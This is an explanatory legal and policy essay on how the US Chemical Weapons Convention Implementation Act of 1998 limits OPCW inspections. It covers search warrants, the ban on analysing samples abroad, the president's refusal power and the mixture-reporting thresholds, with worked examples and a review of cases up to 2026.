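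- An administrative warrant depends on a neutral plan that covers many similar properties, whereas a challenge inspection singles out one site.
- The exception for regulated industries does not fit a pen factory or a detergent maker, which has no reason to expect weapons inspectors.
- The Court had allowed searches for "special needs", such as drug tests on railway workers, but these were searches of people and their belongings, never of business premises.
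- Some lower courts had allowed national security searches without a warrant, but only for electronic surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

They concluded that a judge would have to reject the application or ignore the Fourth Amendment. Their case is strongest on administrative warrants, because having an accuser choose the plant is the opposite of what the Court approved in *Camara* and *Barlow's*. Other parts are weaker, such as the argument that a judge should refuse because chemical weapons are so easy to move and hide that inspectors would probably find nothing. Drugs are also easy to move and hide, so by that reasoning judges would rarely let the police search for them.

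The 1998 Act met several of these objections. Its warrant section does not stop courts from blocking an inspection, and section 503 provides for expedited judicial review. No inspector can force entry without a judge's approval. But Congress chose to require a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection without finding out whether the Constitution demands one or would allow something less strict. That choice affects what the United States can say to other members if an inspection fails.

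### The treaty's own clause on constitutional searches

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections, allows for countries' constitutional limits on searches. Under paragraph 41, the inspected state must grant "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" that concern property rights or searches and seizures. It may not use the paragraph to conceal a violation. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort to provide alternative means to clarify" the suspicion that led to the inspection.

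Some of the treaty's American supporters believed that if no judge would issue a warrant, the United States could deny entry without violating the treaty. Hersey and Ventura rejected that reading. They argued that a state that kept inspectors out could offer little besides its own assurances, and that nobody would have requested an inspection if those were enough. If Iran turned inspectors away to protect a factory owner's rights, they wrote, the United States would reasonably suspect a cover-up, and it could hardly expect other governments to be more trusting when it did the same.

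Rotunda had the opposite objection to the clause, which he thought protected too little. Only the government can invoke it, so it gives a plant owner no direct protection. Inspectors also cannot tell whether a government is using the Constitution to hide a violation unless they inspect the plant.

The wording supports a middle position. "Taking into account" is weaker than "subject to", and the state must still allow as much access as possible. A state with a constitutional problem at one building would still have to open whatever else it lawfully could. But if a court has forbidden entry to the whole site, the state may have no lawful way to let inspectors past the fence.

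Paragraph 41 also refers only to constitutional obligations. If the Fourth Amendment requires a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection, the United States can rely on the paragraph when a judge refuses one. If an administrative warrant would have satisfied the Constitution, the obstacle is a statute that Congress could have written differently. Paragraph 41 does not mention statutes, and the general law of treaties would not excuse the failure to give inspectors access either. The Supreme Court has never decided which kind of warrant the Constitution requires, so American diplomats would have to argue the point without a ruling.

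### A worked example

Suppose a foreign government believes a company is making a nerve agent in an undeclared warehouse in Ohio. The government's request to the OPCW names the warehouse and the suspected violation but leaves out the source of the information, to protect an informant inside the company. The owner refuses to let inspectors in.

According to Hersey and Ventura, the treaty's timetable starts when the OPCW notifies Washington, at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The inspectors must reach the site within 24 hours of arriving in the country and get inside within 108 hours of arriving. The table assumes that they arrive as early as the rules allow.

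| Hours after the OPCW notifies Washington | Treaty timetable | Procedure under the 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspection team prepares to travel | The National Authority decides when to notify the owner |
| 12 | The team lands | The government asks for consent, and the owner refuses |
| 36 | The team should be at the site | The government applies to a judge, without the owner present |
| 120 | The team should have access inside | Officials can let the team in only if the judge has issued a warrant |

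The government therefore has up to five days. Section 305 sets no deadline for the judge, but American judges often decide on search warrants within hours. Time would be short if the owner also went to court, but time is probably not the main obstacle.

The evidence needed for a warrant is a bigger problem. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge weighs all the circumstances to decide whether there is a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. When the information comes from an informant, the judge considers how reliable the informant is and how they learned it. In *Gates*, an anonymous letter accusing a couple of trafficking drugs was enough because the police had confirmed parts of it.

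In the Ohio case, the government could say in its affidavit that a foreign state suspects the warehouse, but it could not say who the informant is, or what they saw and when. It might also be unable to identify the room or the equipment, although the warrant has to specify the areas and items that inspectors may examine. The treaty obliges the accuser to supply the information on which its suspicion rests, so Hersey and Ventura go too far when they write that "mere written allegations" are enough for a request. But the treaty sets no standard of proof, and nobody at the OPCW has to test whether the information would satisfy an American judge.

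The accusing state could tell Washington more in confidence, but this could expose an informant. The notice to the owner must include all "appropriate" evidence from the accuser, and the owner may be the person the informant is betraying. The government could argue that an informant's name is not appropriate to pass on, but a foreign intelligence service might not want to depend on that argument.

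American investigators could also look for their own evidence, such as unusual chemical purchases or a former employee willing to talk. The police did much the same in *Gates*. Five days is not long for this. If the FBI did find enough to satisfy a judge, it could search the warehouse without waiting for the OPCW.

If the judge refuses the warrant, the inspectors must stay outside, but they can still monitor the exits and take samples of air, soil and waste water around the edge of the site. The drafts that Stockton and colleagues studied included these powers, and the final treaty kept them. Traces of a nerve agent in a drain would give the government new evidence to take back to the judge. Clean samples would prove much less, because a small, careful operation might release nothing.

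### Has the government ever sought a warrant?

No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the government has never needed a criminal warrant for one. It is unclear whether it has ever applied for an administrative warrant. It has been able to do so since June 1999, when an executive order authorized the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and carry out certain warrants under section 305, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The President must report to Congress every year on inspections in the United States, in classified and unclassified versions, and a refusal could appear in either.

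Refusals are probably rare. The main chemical trade association supported the treaty, and a firm that refused a routine inspection would usually delay it by a few days at most. The firm would also draw the attention of the government that licenses its plants and, in many cases, buys its products.

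## Why may no chemical sample leave the United States for analysis?

Inspectors at an American plant may ask for samples, but the samples may not leave the country. The Senate demanded this in 1997, mainly to protect the trade secrets of American chemical companies, and Congress made it law the following year. The OPCW has approved two American laboratories to analyse samples, so inspectors can still get a detailed analysis. But the federal government owns both, and in a challenge inspection the government itself may be under suspicion.

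### What a sample can show

Managers decide what goes into a plant's records, so a firm that secretly makes a nerve agent can list the raw materials as pesticide ingredients. Chemical traces are harder to falsify because they stay behind in reactors, gaskets, soil and waste water. Chemists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California explained in 2003 that they look for a weapon's ingredients and breakdown products as well as the weapon itself. They also look for the compounds that bleach would leave if someone had used it to clean the equipment. Amy Smithson, who had criticised the American exemptions before they became law, wrote in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that samples can provide "the strongest evidence of an illicit chemical weapons program".

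### The treaty's procedure

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the general rules for sampling. Someone from the plant or the host government takes the sample when the inspectors ask for it, and the inspectors watch. The inspectors may take it themselves only if the plant or the government has agreed in advance. The host government may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate.

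Samples should be analysed on site where possible. Inspectors may use approved equipment they have brought, or ask the host to do the analysis in front of them. If the team "deems it necessary", it must transfer samples to designated laboratories, which the OPCW has accredited for this work. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories, and at least two must analyse the samples. He is also responsible for keeping the samples secure and confidential. His staff must account for all the material, recover whatever is left over and describe the laboratories' methods in the inspection report.

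These paragraphs give the host government no veto over the transfer of samples or the choice of laboratories. The drafters clearly expected samples to cross borders. Samples that inspectors carry are inviolable and exempt from customs duties, even when the team passes through other member states.

The treaty requires inspectors to take samples at Schedule 2 plants, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for firms from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles inspections of private plants. It permits sampling at Schedule 3 plants and at makers of unscheduled organic chemicals, and does not rule it out at Schedule 1 plants. Inspectors usually take samples to check that a plant has no undeclared scheduled chemicals.

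According to the guide, inspectors at an American plant divide each sample into eight portions. They analyze two on site and reserve four for laboratories elsewhere. The US government keeps one, and the last stays in the joint custody of the government and the inspectors, so that both sides have material they can trust if they later disagree about a result.

### The American rule

Section 304(f)(1) of the 1998 Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, sets three rules:

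- the head of the US National Authority may require a plant to give inspectors a sample;
- the owner, or whoever is in charge of the site, decides who takes it;
- no sample may go for analysis "to any laboratory outside the territory of the United States".

The ban on sending samples abroad for analysis carries out Condition 18 of the Senate's resolution. It makes no exception for laboratories in allied countries, or for a firm that would welcome a foreign laboratory's help in clearing its name. It also covers samples from government sites, so it is broader than it needs to be to protect companies' trade secrets.

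The owner's right to decide who takes the sample is a much smaller departure from the treaty, which already has the host side take samples unless the parties agree otherwise. A dishonest manager gains little by taking the sample while inspectors watch, and where it is taken matters more. In the United States, the plant's facility agreement normally fixes the sampling points. If there is no agreement, officials must consider the points the plant already uses.

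The State Department's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999) set out the procedure for sampling. When inspectors request a sample, the leader of the American escort team tells the plant, which may volunteer one or explain why it objects. If it does not volunteer, it must still provide the sample unless the responsible department (Commerce, for private plants) doubts that the request meets certain conditions. Sampling must serve the aims of the inspection, respect the treaty's confidentiality rules, pose no threat to US national security, and avoid endangering the plant or needlessly disrupting its work. The State Department decides doubtful cases with other agencies, and the plant may keep its sample if the request fails any condition. A firm that wilfully refuses to provide a required sample risks a fine of up to $48,119 per violation.

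Most of these conditions repeat safeguards in the treaty. The national security condition is not in the treaty's general sampling rules, and it lets the government withhold a sample altogether, whichever laboratory would have analysed it.

The rules are tighter still for challenge inspections. The American escorts may negotiate limits on where, when and how inspectors take samples, how they analyse them, and whether the samples leave the site. Inspectors need consent or a criminal search warrant even to sample the strip of land around the site, which can be up to 50 metres wide. In the Ohio example, a judge who refused a warrant for the warehouse could also stop inspectors from testing the soil outside its fence.

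### The objections and the mobile laboratory

Critics of the export ban worried most that other countries would copy it. In the Senate on 22 May 1998, Joseph Biden said that it "opens a huge loophole for countries that may violate" the treaty. He feared that a violator would one day use the exemption and then attack American troops or civilians with its hidden weapons. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001) that the exemptions in the 1998 Act were having a "corrosive effect". He reported that Russia and India had taken steps to copy the American provisions. India's law contains an identical ban.

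The ban would affect few inspections if Smithson was right to predict, in her 1998 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that inspectors would rarely send samples away because they carry their own equipment. But she also thought that in those rare cases a detailed analysis might be crucial to finding out whether a country had cheated.

American officials also suggested that the United States buy one or more mobile laboratories, developed by the Defense Department, and donate them to the OPCW. Inspectors could use the laboratories in the United States and in countries that Washington suspected of making weapons. They could then analyze samples more fully without sending them across a border.

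Smithson thought the plan would fail. Inspectors may bring only approved equipment, and a mobile laboratory was not on the list. Adding it would have required the consent of the Executive Council and of the conference of all member states, where many governments had already voted to weaken the inspectors' existing instruments. Without approval, any country could refuse to admit the laboratory. It also lacked OPCW accreditation, so its results would have had no official standing. Other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as the United States would doubt a suspected country's analysis of its own sample.

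The problems of approval and accreditation were administrative, and the OPCW's members could have solved them with enough support. The last objection depends on who would have run the laboratory. If the OPCW's own chemists had run it, the analysis would not have been American in any important sense, although some governments might still have distrusted equipment from the Pentagon.

A more modest version of the idea went ahead. By 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had a contract with an Army laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, to send a mobile laboratory to inspected plants when necessary. The mobile laboratory can analyze samples if the inspectors have no equipment and the plant cannot do the analysis itself. It can also check the inspectors' result or help resolve an ambiguity. But it serves the American side, and its instruments are similar to the OPCW's, so it offers mainly a second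 reading rather than a deeper analysis.

### Are American laboratories enough?

The government's best reply is that samples don't need to go abroad, because the United States has two designated laboratories, the Army's at Edgewood and Lawrence Livermore's Forensic Science Center.

The United States had at most one designated laboratory until February 2003, when the OPCW certified Livermore, which the State Department had picked in 2000 to become the second. The treaty requires two laboratories for off-site analysis. For almost six years after ratification, therefore, no off-site analysis of an American sample could have satisfied both the treaty and the Senate's condition that samples stay in the country.

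The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) listed both Edgewood and Livermore in March 2026. To keep full status, a laboratory needs at least two A's and a B in its last three OPCW tests. Edgewood had three A's, and Livermore had a B from 2023 followed by A's in 2024 and 2025.

The OPCW sends no samples to a laboratory it has suspended. If either American laboratory did badly enough to lose its place, even temporarily, the United States would again have only one. India already seems to be in this position, since one of its two laboratories received two C's and a B in its latest tests.

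The American rule has little effect on off-site analysis in the United States, but it would end such analysis almost everywhere else if every country adopted it. The OPCW's list had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including four laboratories that were temporarily suspended. Only China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. In the other 188 member states, inspectors could not obtain the two laboratory analyses that the treaty requires without sending samples abroad. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that any laboratory in any member state may seek designation, but passing the tests takes time and considerable skill. Many members have no laboratory that could pass them.

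An analysis at Edgewood and Livermore can satisfy the treaty, because the general rules require two designated laboratories and do not say where they must be. But the Director-General is entitled to choose from the whole list, and American law limits him to these two. If he chose laboratories in Switzerland and Finland, the United States would have to block the transfer and would then be in breach of the treaty. American compliance therefore depends on his willingness to choose the two American laboratories.

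The ban's supporters have a reasonable concern about the choice of laboratory. The list includes military laboratories in China, Iran and Russia, and Washington cannot exclude them under the treaty's general rules. A sample from a production line may contain impurities and by-products that reveal how a company makes its product. Tucker, in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), reports that Garrity Baker of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, feared such details could reach competitors. Tucker thought this fear exaggerated, because the OPCW had handled large amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. Even so, a company might reasonably not want an Iranian defence laboratory to analyse its product. Congress could instead have barred samples from being sent to certain laboratories, or required American consent to the choice. Either rule might still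 have conflicted with the treaty, but inspectors could have used some laboratories outside the United States.

Other governments' trust in an American result would depend partly on the safeguards. In a February 2003 exercise, the OPCW sent samples from a mock inspection in Singapore to laboratories in the United States, Britain and South Africa, including Lawrence Livermore. It added a blank and a quality-control sample, and an inspector from Zimbabwe checked the seals and weights at Livermore. Similar precautions would make it harder for an American laboratory to swap a sample or report a false result unnoticed. The exercise also showed a drawback of sending samples abroad, as paperwork and customs problems delayed their arrival in California by a week.

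These precautions would probably be enough for a routine inspection of a private company. The federal government has little reason to lie for a pesticide maker, and a false result would require both laboratories to make the same mistake or take part in a deception. The precautions would be less convincing in a challenge inspection if another state accused the US government of making weapons. The accuser would have to rely on results from two laboratories that belong to the accused government, one of them run by the Army.

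### A compound missing from the database

Suppose inspectors visit a pesticide plant in Texas and ask for a sample from a waste pipe. They analyse it with a portable gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the sample into its components, breaks up their molecules and records the pattern of fragments. These patterns help identify the components. The inspectors search the OPCW's database for matching patterns but find none for one component.

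The inspectors might easily have missed the compound, because they often protect trade secrets by setting the machine to show only matches with the database. In this case the company has agreed to let them see everything. Its manager says the compound is a harmless by-product.

The lack of a match does not prove him right. Tucker put the database at about 2,000 scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. But the schedules cover whole families of compounds, and Lawrence Livermore estimated that they include tens of thousands of chemicals, most of which nobody has ever made. The unknown compound might be a scheduled chemical missing from the database, or a new weapon that the schedules do not list.

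The inspectors can ask for records, run the sample again or have the plant's chemists test it. The Army's mobile laboratory could check the reading. But all these tests may produce the same chemical fingerprint without identifying the compound. The portable machine also cannot measure how much of the compound is present.

Edgewood and Livermore could go further. Livermore's account of its certification tests shows how its chemists would probably proceed:

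1. They screen the sample for telltale elements. The nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, for example, while another, VX, contains phosphorus, nitrogen and sulphur.
2. They use other instruments, including nuclear magnetic resonance, to work out how the atoms fit together.
3. They take the compound they suspect from their stocks, or make a tiny amount of it, and run it through the same machines. If the readings are identical, they have identified it.

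In a certification test, the laboratory has 15 days to do this, and the OPCW requires at least two different techniques for a positive identification. In one test, Livermore's chemists found a compound that contained sulphur, phosphorus and nitrogen and weighed about as much as a known nerve agent, but its structure differed from that of any nerve agent. Another laboratory had made it as a decoy, and Livermore would have failed the test if it had reported the compound as a Schedule 1 chemical. A similar result in Texas would support the manager's story.

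The table compares what inspectors could learn from each kind of analysis. The last two rows are judgements about how other governments would react.

| Question | Portable equipment at the plant | Two US laboratories | Laboratories abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chemical in the database present? | Yes, down to about 1–10 parts per million | Yes, at much lower levels | Yes, at much lower levels |
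| What is a compound missing from the database? | Often no answer | Usually an answer, given time | Usually an answer, given time |
| Would a clean result settle doubts about a private firm? | Sometimes | Probably | Probably |
| Would it settle doubts about the US government? | Unlikely | Doubtful | More likely |

Foreign laboratories would analyze samples little better than American ones, since the OPCW holds both to the same standard. But they are independent of the US government, which matters most when that government is suspected of a violation.

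They would not remove another obstacle, the Commerce Department rules that limit the analysis of a sample to checking for undeclared scheduled chemicals unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the plant. In the Texas case, a laboratory in any country might therefore report that the compound was not on the schedules without identifying it.

### How often do inspectors take samples?

For many years, inspectors took few samples at industrial plants. Lawrence Livermore reported in 2003 that designated laboratories had examined only samples prepared for tests and exercises. One of its chemists, Armando Alcaraz, expected real samples to arrive several times a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, by June 2006 inspectors had taken samples at Schedule 2 plants only a few times, at the request of the country concerned. They had taken none at Schedule 3 plants or at plants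 that made unscheduled organic chemicals.

Tucker gives several reasons why sampling at Schedule 2 plants was uncommon. The portable analysis equipment weighed 1,500 kilograms, so flying it to a plant was expensive and awkward. Some companies feared that sampling would expose their secrets. Several governments claimed that sampling at these plants was voluntary, although the treaty makes it mandatory. Britain allowed it and urged others to do the same. In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to make it more common.

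Inspectors have since extended the practice to plants where sampling is optional, such as the British maker of unscheduled organic chemicals that they sampled in 2025. None of these accounts mentions an industrial sample sent off-site for analysis, in the United States or elsewhere, so the American ban may never have kept a sample from leaving the country.

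## Which sites can national law keep inspectors out of altogether?

The American rules on warrants and samples limit how an inspection proceeds, but other parts of the 1998 Act can keep inspectors out of a site entirely. Section 307 lets the President refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Sections 402 and 403, which include a rule on mixtures, exempt some plants from reporting their chemicals and from routine inspection. When Congress passed the Act, the President's power to refuse caused more alarm than the mixtures rule, which takes effect without a presidential decision. No President has ever received a request for a challenge inspection.

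### The President's power to refuse

Under Section 307, which is a single sentence, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The U.S. Code shows no amendment to the section since 1998.

The wording is broad. "Any facility" covers private factories as well as army depots, and the section applies to both routine and challenge inspections. The Act defines the United States to include all places under its jurisdiction or control, which arguably takes in military bases abroad, such as Guantánamo Bay, where Cuba has accused the United States of violating the treaty. The threat need only be possible, and the President does not have to give reasons, consult anyone or offer the inspectors an alternative.

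Under section 307, the President must act "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", so using the section to hide a nerve-agent plant would exceed the power. But the Act does not assign anyone to check. It bars courts from reviewing the President's objections to individual inspectors but does not mention review of refused inspections, so a lawsuit over a refusal may be possible. The site's owner would be the most obvious person to sue, but would usually welcome the refusal. The President's annual report to Congress must describe inspections that other countries have disrupted or delayed, but the Act does not expressly require a list of those refused in the United States.

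Article IX of the treaty obliges each member to permit a challenge inspection and makes no exception for national security. The drafters dealt with military secrets through managed access. For example, if the accused site is a hangar that contains a secret aircraft, the host government may cover the aircraft, switch off computers, remove sensitive papers and, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a particular room. It must still help the inspectors find out whether the hangar contains chemical weapons. Under section 307, however, the President could keep the whole team outside the base.

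| | Managed access under the treaty | Refusal under section 307 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government may protect | Particular rooms, equipment and information | The whole site |
| Grounds | The material is sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons | The inspection may threaten national security |
| What it must still offer | Access to the rest, and other evidence of compliance | Nothing |

Section 307 allows the President to refuse an inspection but never requires it, so the United States can keep the section in force and still comply with the treaty. The country would breach the treaty only if a President used section 307 to refuse an inspection that the treaty requires. That President could not easily rely on the treaty's clause about constitutional limits on searches, because section 307 is only a statute. By contrast, the ban on sending samples abroad leaves officials no discretion.

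### "Boilerplate" that nobody would use

Clinton administration officials played down section 307. According to Smithson, some called it boilerplate that would protect the country against frivolous requests, while others said it was harmless because no President would ever invoke it.

These two defences are hard to combine, because the section protects against frivolous requests only if a President is prepared to use it. Smithson rejected both, and pointed out that the treaty already deters and punishes abuse. For example, the Executive Council can consider making a state that requested an abusive inspection pay some of the cost. But the Council would struggle to stop such an inspection, because that takes 31 votes. A request that was merely weak or mischievous would probably go ahead, so a government worried about harassment had some reason to want its own safeguard, though it did not need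 one as broad as section 307.

Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, responded to the claim that the power would go unused. He told the Senate on 22 May 1998 that if nobody meant to use it, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". It would also make cheats harder to catch. José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, told the *New York Times* that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty's implementation.

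Tucker thought section 307 the most damaging of the American exemptions. Even if no President used it, he argued in 2001, a country such as Iran might claim the same right to refuse inspections, and the United States would have little standing to object. He doubted that Congress would repeal all the exemptions. The Clinton administration had been reluctant to reopen them because it had accepted them in a deal with Senate leaders, but George W. Bush, who had just taken office, was not bound by that deal. Tucker suggested that Bush pledge not to invoke section 307 during his presidency. The United States could then request a challenge inspection elsewhere without the accused government citing an American right to refuse.

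Bush does not appear to have made the pledge. The United States would have given up little by making it if, as officials said, it never intended to use the power. The gain would have been modest, though, because the pledge would have lapsed when Bush left office. It would also have had no legal effect on other countries' statutes, such as India's, which contains a similar power.

### Has any country requested a challenge inspection?

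No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request appears to have followed by the end of November 2026. No member had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating alleged chemical weapons use by July 2025 either. The OPCW trains inspectors for both. It has instead sent teams on special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain under other parts of the treaty or decisions of its governing bodies.

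By 2001 American intelligence officials had told Congress that Iran held several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, yet the United States did not ask the OPCW to inspect. Tucker suggested that it may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection on American soil in return. Donald Mahley, a State Department official, gave another reason in an interview reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). He said the United States worried about the political damage if an inspection failed.

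Syria offered a stronger case for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in the rebel-held town of Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still described a request for such an inspection as "uncharted territory".

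Sudan is the most recent case. The United States determined in 2025 that chemical weapons had been used there the year before, in the war between the army and a rival paramilitary force. Sudan denies it. Other governments have since taken almost every step short of a challenge inspection:

- In 2025 Chad, Benin and Mauritania sought clarification through the OPCW, as allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges Further Probe* recounts.
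- In March 2026 American diplomats urged Sudan to declare any chemical munitions and production plants, in the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026).
- In July 2026 Washington added new sanctions, including limits on Sudan's state-owned airlines, according to Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*.
- In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that some members had asked for explanations under Article IX and that her staff had offered Sudan technical help. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, carried her remarks.

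The evidence against Sudan also grew. In September 2026 the *Washington Post* described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to two sites linked to making and testing them. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses and found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals, but could not establish that weapons were the cause. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) covers both investigations. Experts consulted by the *Post* said that settling the matter would require access to sites and witnesses, which a challenge inspection is designed to provide. The National (2026) pointed out that month that any member could have requested one and that Sudan could not simply have refused it.

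Governments seem to prefer asking for clarification to requesting a challenge inspection. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used the treaty's clarification procedure, and Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France wrote to the Council about the case again in May. By 2001 China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were arguing that a state must exhaust such consultations before requesting a challenge inspection. The treaty does not require this, but in practice states have behaved much as if it did.

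Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer challenge inspections went unused, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof others would expect. He later proposed using the inspections for minor questions first, such as whether a state should have declared a particular plant, but no government has tried this. A dispute over a declaration would carry less political risk than an accusation of making weapons.

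The record therefore provides little evidence about the effect of section 307. As predicted, no President has used it against a challenge inspection, but no President has had the chance. Section 307 also cannot explain why challenge inspections have never happened, since nobody has requested one even in countries with no comparable law. It may still have had some influence, because a government thinking of accusing the United States would know that the President could refuse an inspection without breaking American law, and American officials thinking of accusing another country might expect it to cite section 307 in response. Governments weigh these considerations in private, so their effect is very hard to measure.

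### Mixtures that firms need not report

The exemption in Section 402 requires no decision by the President. Nobody in the United States has to report a substance, or accept a routine inspection to verify it, if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The exemption does not apply to challenge inspections, so a plant below these thresholds can still face one if another state suspects a violation.

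Some exemption of this kind is necessary because many everyday products contain small amounts of scheduled chemicals, and inspecting every plant that handles them would waste the OPCW's time. Under the treaty, states generally need not declare mixtures with low concentrations of these chemicals unless the chemical would be easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The drafters left the OPCW's members to agree on guidelines.

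Smithson reported that American officials and chemical industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments and the OPCW's staff that 30 percent was a suitable concentration threshold. Congress then chose 80 percent for Schedule 3 chemicals. She argued that this was high by any reasonable standard, and that other countries, already angry at the delay in inspecting American companies, might copy the 80 percent threshold.

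The method of measurement raises the threshold further, because firms may calculate the percentage by volume or by weight, whichever is lower. If a Schedule 3 chemical is twice as dense as the liquid it is mixed with, a mixture that is 80 percent chemical by volume is about 89 percent by weight. A mixture that is 85 percent chemical by weight would therefore be exempt.

### A mixture at 50 percent

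Suppose a plant in Louisiana makes phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical used in pesticides and flame retardants that is also a nerve agent precursor. The plant produces it only in a solvent mixture that is half phosphorus trichloride by weight and by volume. In a year, the plant makes 1,000 tonnes of the mixture, containing 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride.

The treaty requires a declaration for any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and allows routine inspections of sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The Louisiana plant is well above both figures if the mixture counts. It counts under a 30 percent rule, so the company must declare the plant, and the OPCW may select it for inspection. Under section 402, however, the countable amount is zero. The table shows the same 1,000 tonnes at different strengths.

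| Share of phosphorus trichloride | Amount in the mixture | 30 percent rule | US 80 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 200 tonnes | Exempt | Exempt |
| 50 percent | 500 tonnes | Declared and open to routine inspection | Exempt |
| 90 percent | 900 tonnes | Declared and open to routine inspection | Declared and open to routine inspection |

The exemption in Section 402 applies regardless of the total amount of the chemical. A plant could make 10,000 tonnes of the 50 percent mixture, containing 5,000 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, and still be exempt. A fixed 30 percent threshold also exempts weaker mixtures however much a plant makes, but it leaves much less of the chemical uncounted.

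If another state suspected the Louisiana plant, it could request a challenge inspection. The owner could then refuse consent and insist on a criminal search warrant, and the President could refuse the inspection under section 307. A plant that drops out of routine inspection is therefore open only to challenge inspections, which the Act makes much harder to carry out.

The exemption probably removes fewer plants than the figures suggest. A company that makes the pure chemical and dilutes it later would still have to report the pure chemical. Many chemical sites also make more than 200 tonnes a year of unscheduled organic chemicals, which opens them to inspection anyway. The Louisiana plant avoids inspection because phosphorus trichloride contains no carbon and the example assumes the site makes nothing else that would open it to inspection. Schedule 3 plants receive few inspections even where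 the rules are stricter, as the British figures show.

Smithson and Domenici were more worried that other countries would copy the rule. Domenici argued that narrower coverage would make it easier for them to hide weapons work in commercial plants. Smithson cited Iraq and the Soviet Union, which had both used civilian industry to hide biological weapons programmes. A chemical plant could serve as a cover in the same way. A government that adopted the 80 percent rule could take such a plant out of routine inspection by slightly lowering the concentration of its product.

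### The OPCW's own thresholds

When Congress passed section 402 in October 1998, the OPCW's members had not yet adopted formal guidelines, so the 80 percent figure departed only from an informal understanding. In May 2000, the conference of all member states adopted decision C-V/DEC.19, which exempted mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor, such as thiodiglycol. American law now conflicted with a formally agreed threshold, because it still exempted mixtures containing between 30 and 80 percent.

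The Commerce Department could close only part of the gap by regulation. The rules it reissued in 2006 required firms to count a Schedule 2 chemical in a mixture at concentrations of 30 percent or more, in line with the OPCW's figure. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals remained 80 percent because section 402 forbids the government to require reports below that level, and only Congress can change that section.

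The 2000 decision left out three highly toxic chemicals on Schedule 2: amiton, a pesticide related to nerve agents; BZ, an incapacitating drug; and PFIB, a poisonous gas that can form when companies make non-stick plastics. The conference set limits for these in decision C-14/DEC.4 in December 2009. It exempted mixtures containing 1 percent or less of the chemical. Mixtures containing more than 1 percent and up to 10 percent are exempt only if the plant's annual amount of the chemical stays below the level that triggers inspections, which is one tonne for amiton and PFIB and 10 kilograms for BZ.

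The Act's 10 percent threshold, which had seemed cautious compared with the 80 percent one, now conflicts with the OPCW's guidelines too. A plant that processes 100 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 5 percent PFIB handles five tonnes of PFIB, five times the level at which the OPCW's exemption ends. But under section 402, the American government cannot make the company report it. The Commerce Department could lower its threshold for these three chemicals from 30 to 10 percent, but no further. Few plants are likely to be affected, because the chemicals have little commercial use. The three chemicals are also more dangerous than most of the others on Schedule 2.

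### By-products in waste

Section 403 is much narrower than its title suggests. It exempts only unscheduled organic chemicals that are accidental by-products, that the company does not isolate for use or sale, and that end up in a waste stream. A factory that releases such a compound through its chimney or drain does not have to report it as production.

The section 403 exemption keeps little of value from inspectors, since the company has not collected the chemical. The exemption does not cover scheduled chemicals in waste, so a company that found PFIB in its waste gas could not rely on it, although the company might still be exempt under section 402 if the concentration was low. Section 403 also does not stop inspectors from checking the waste pipes of a plant that is open to inspection for other reasons. In the Texas example, inspectors could still ask for a sample of the unknown compound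 because they were there to check the plant's pesticide production.

### Does the limit of 20 inspections narrow the treaty?

The Act also appears to limit routine inspections to 20 a year when the government seeks an administrative warrant for a Schedule 3 plant or a maker of unscheduled organic chemicals. The limit applies only after an owner has refused consent.

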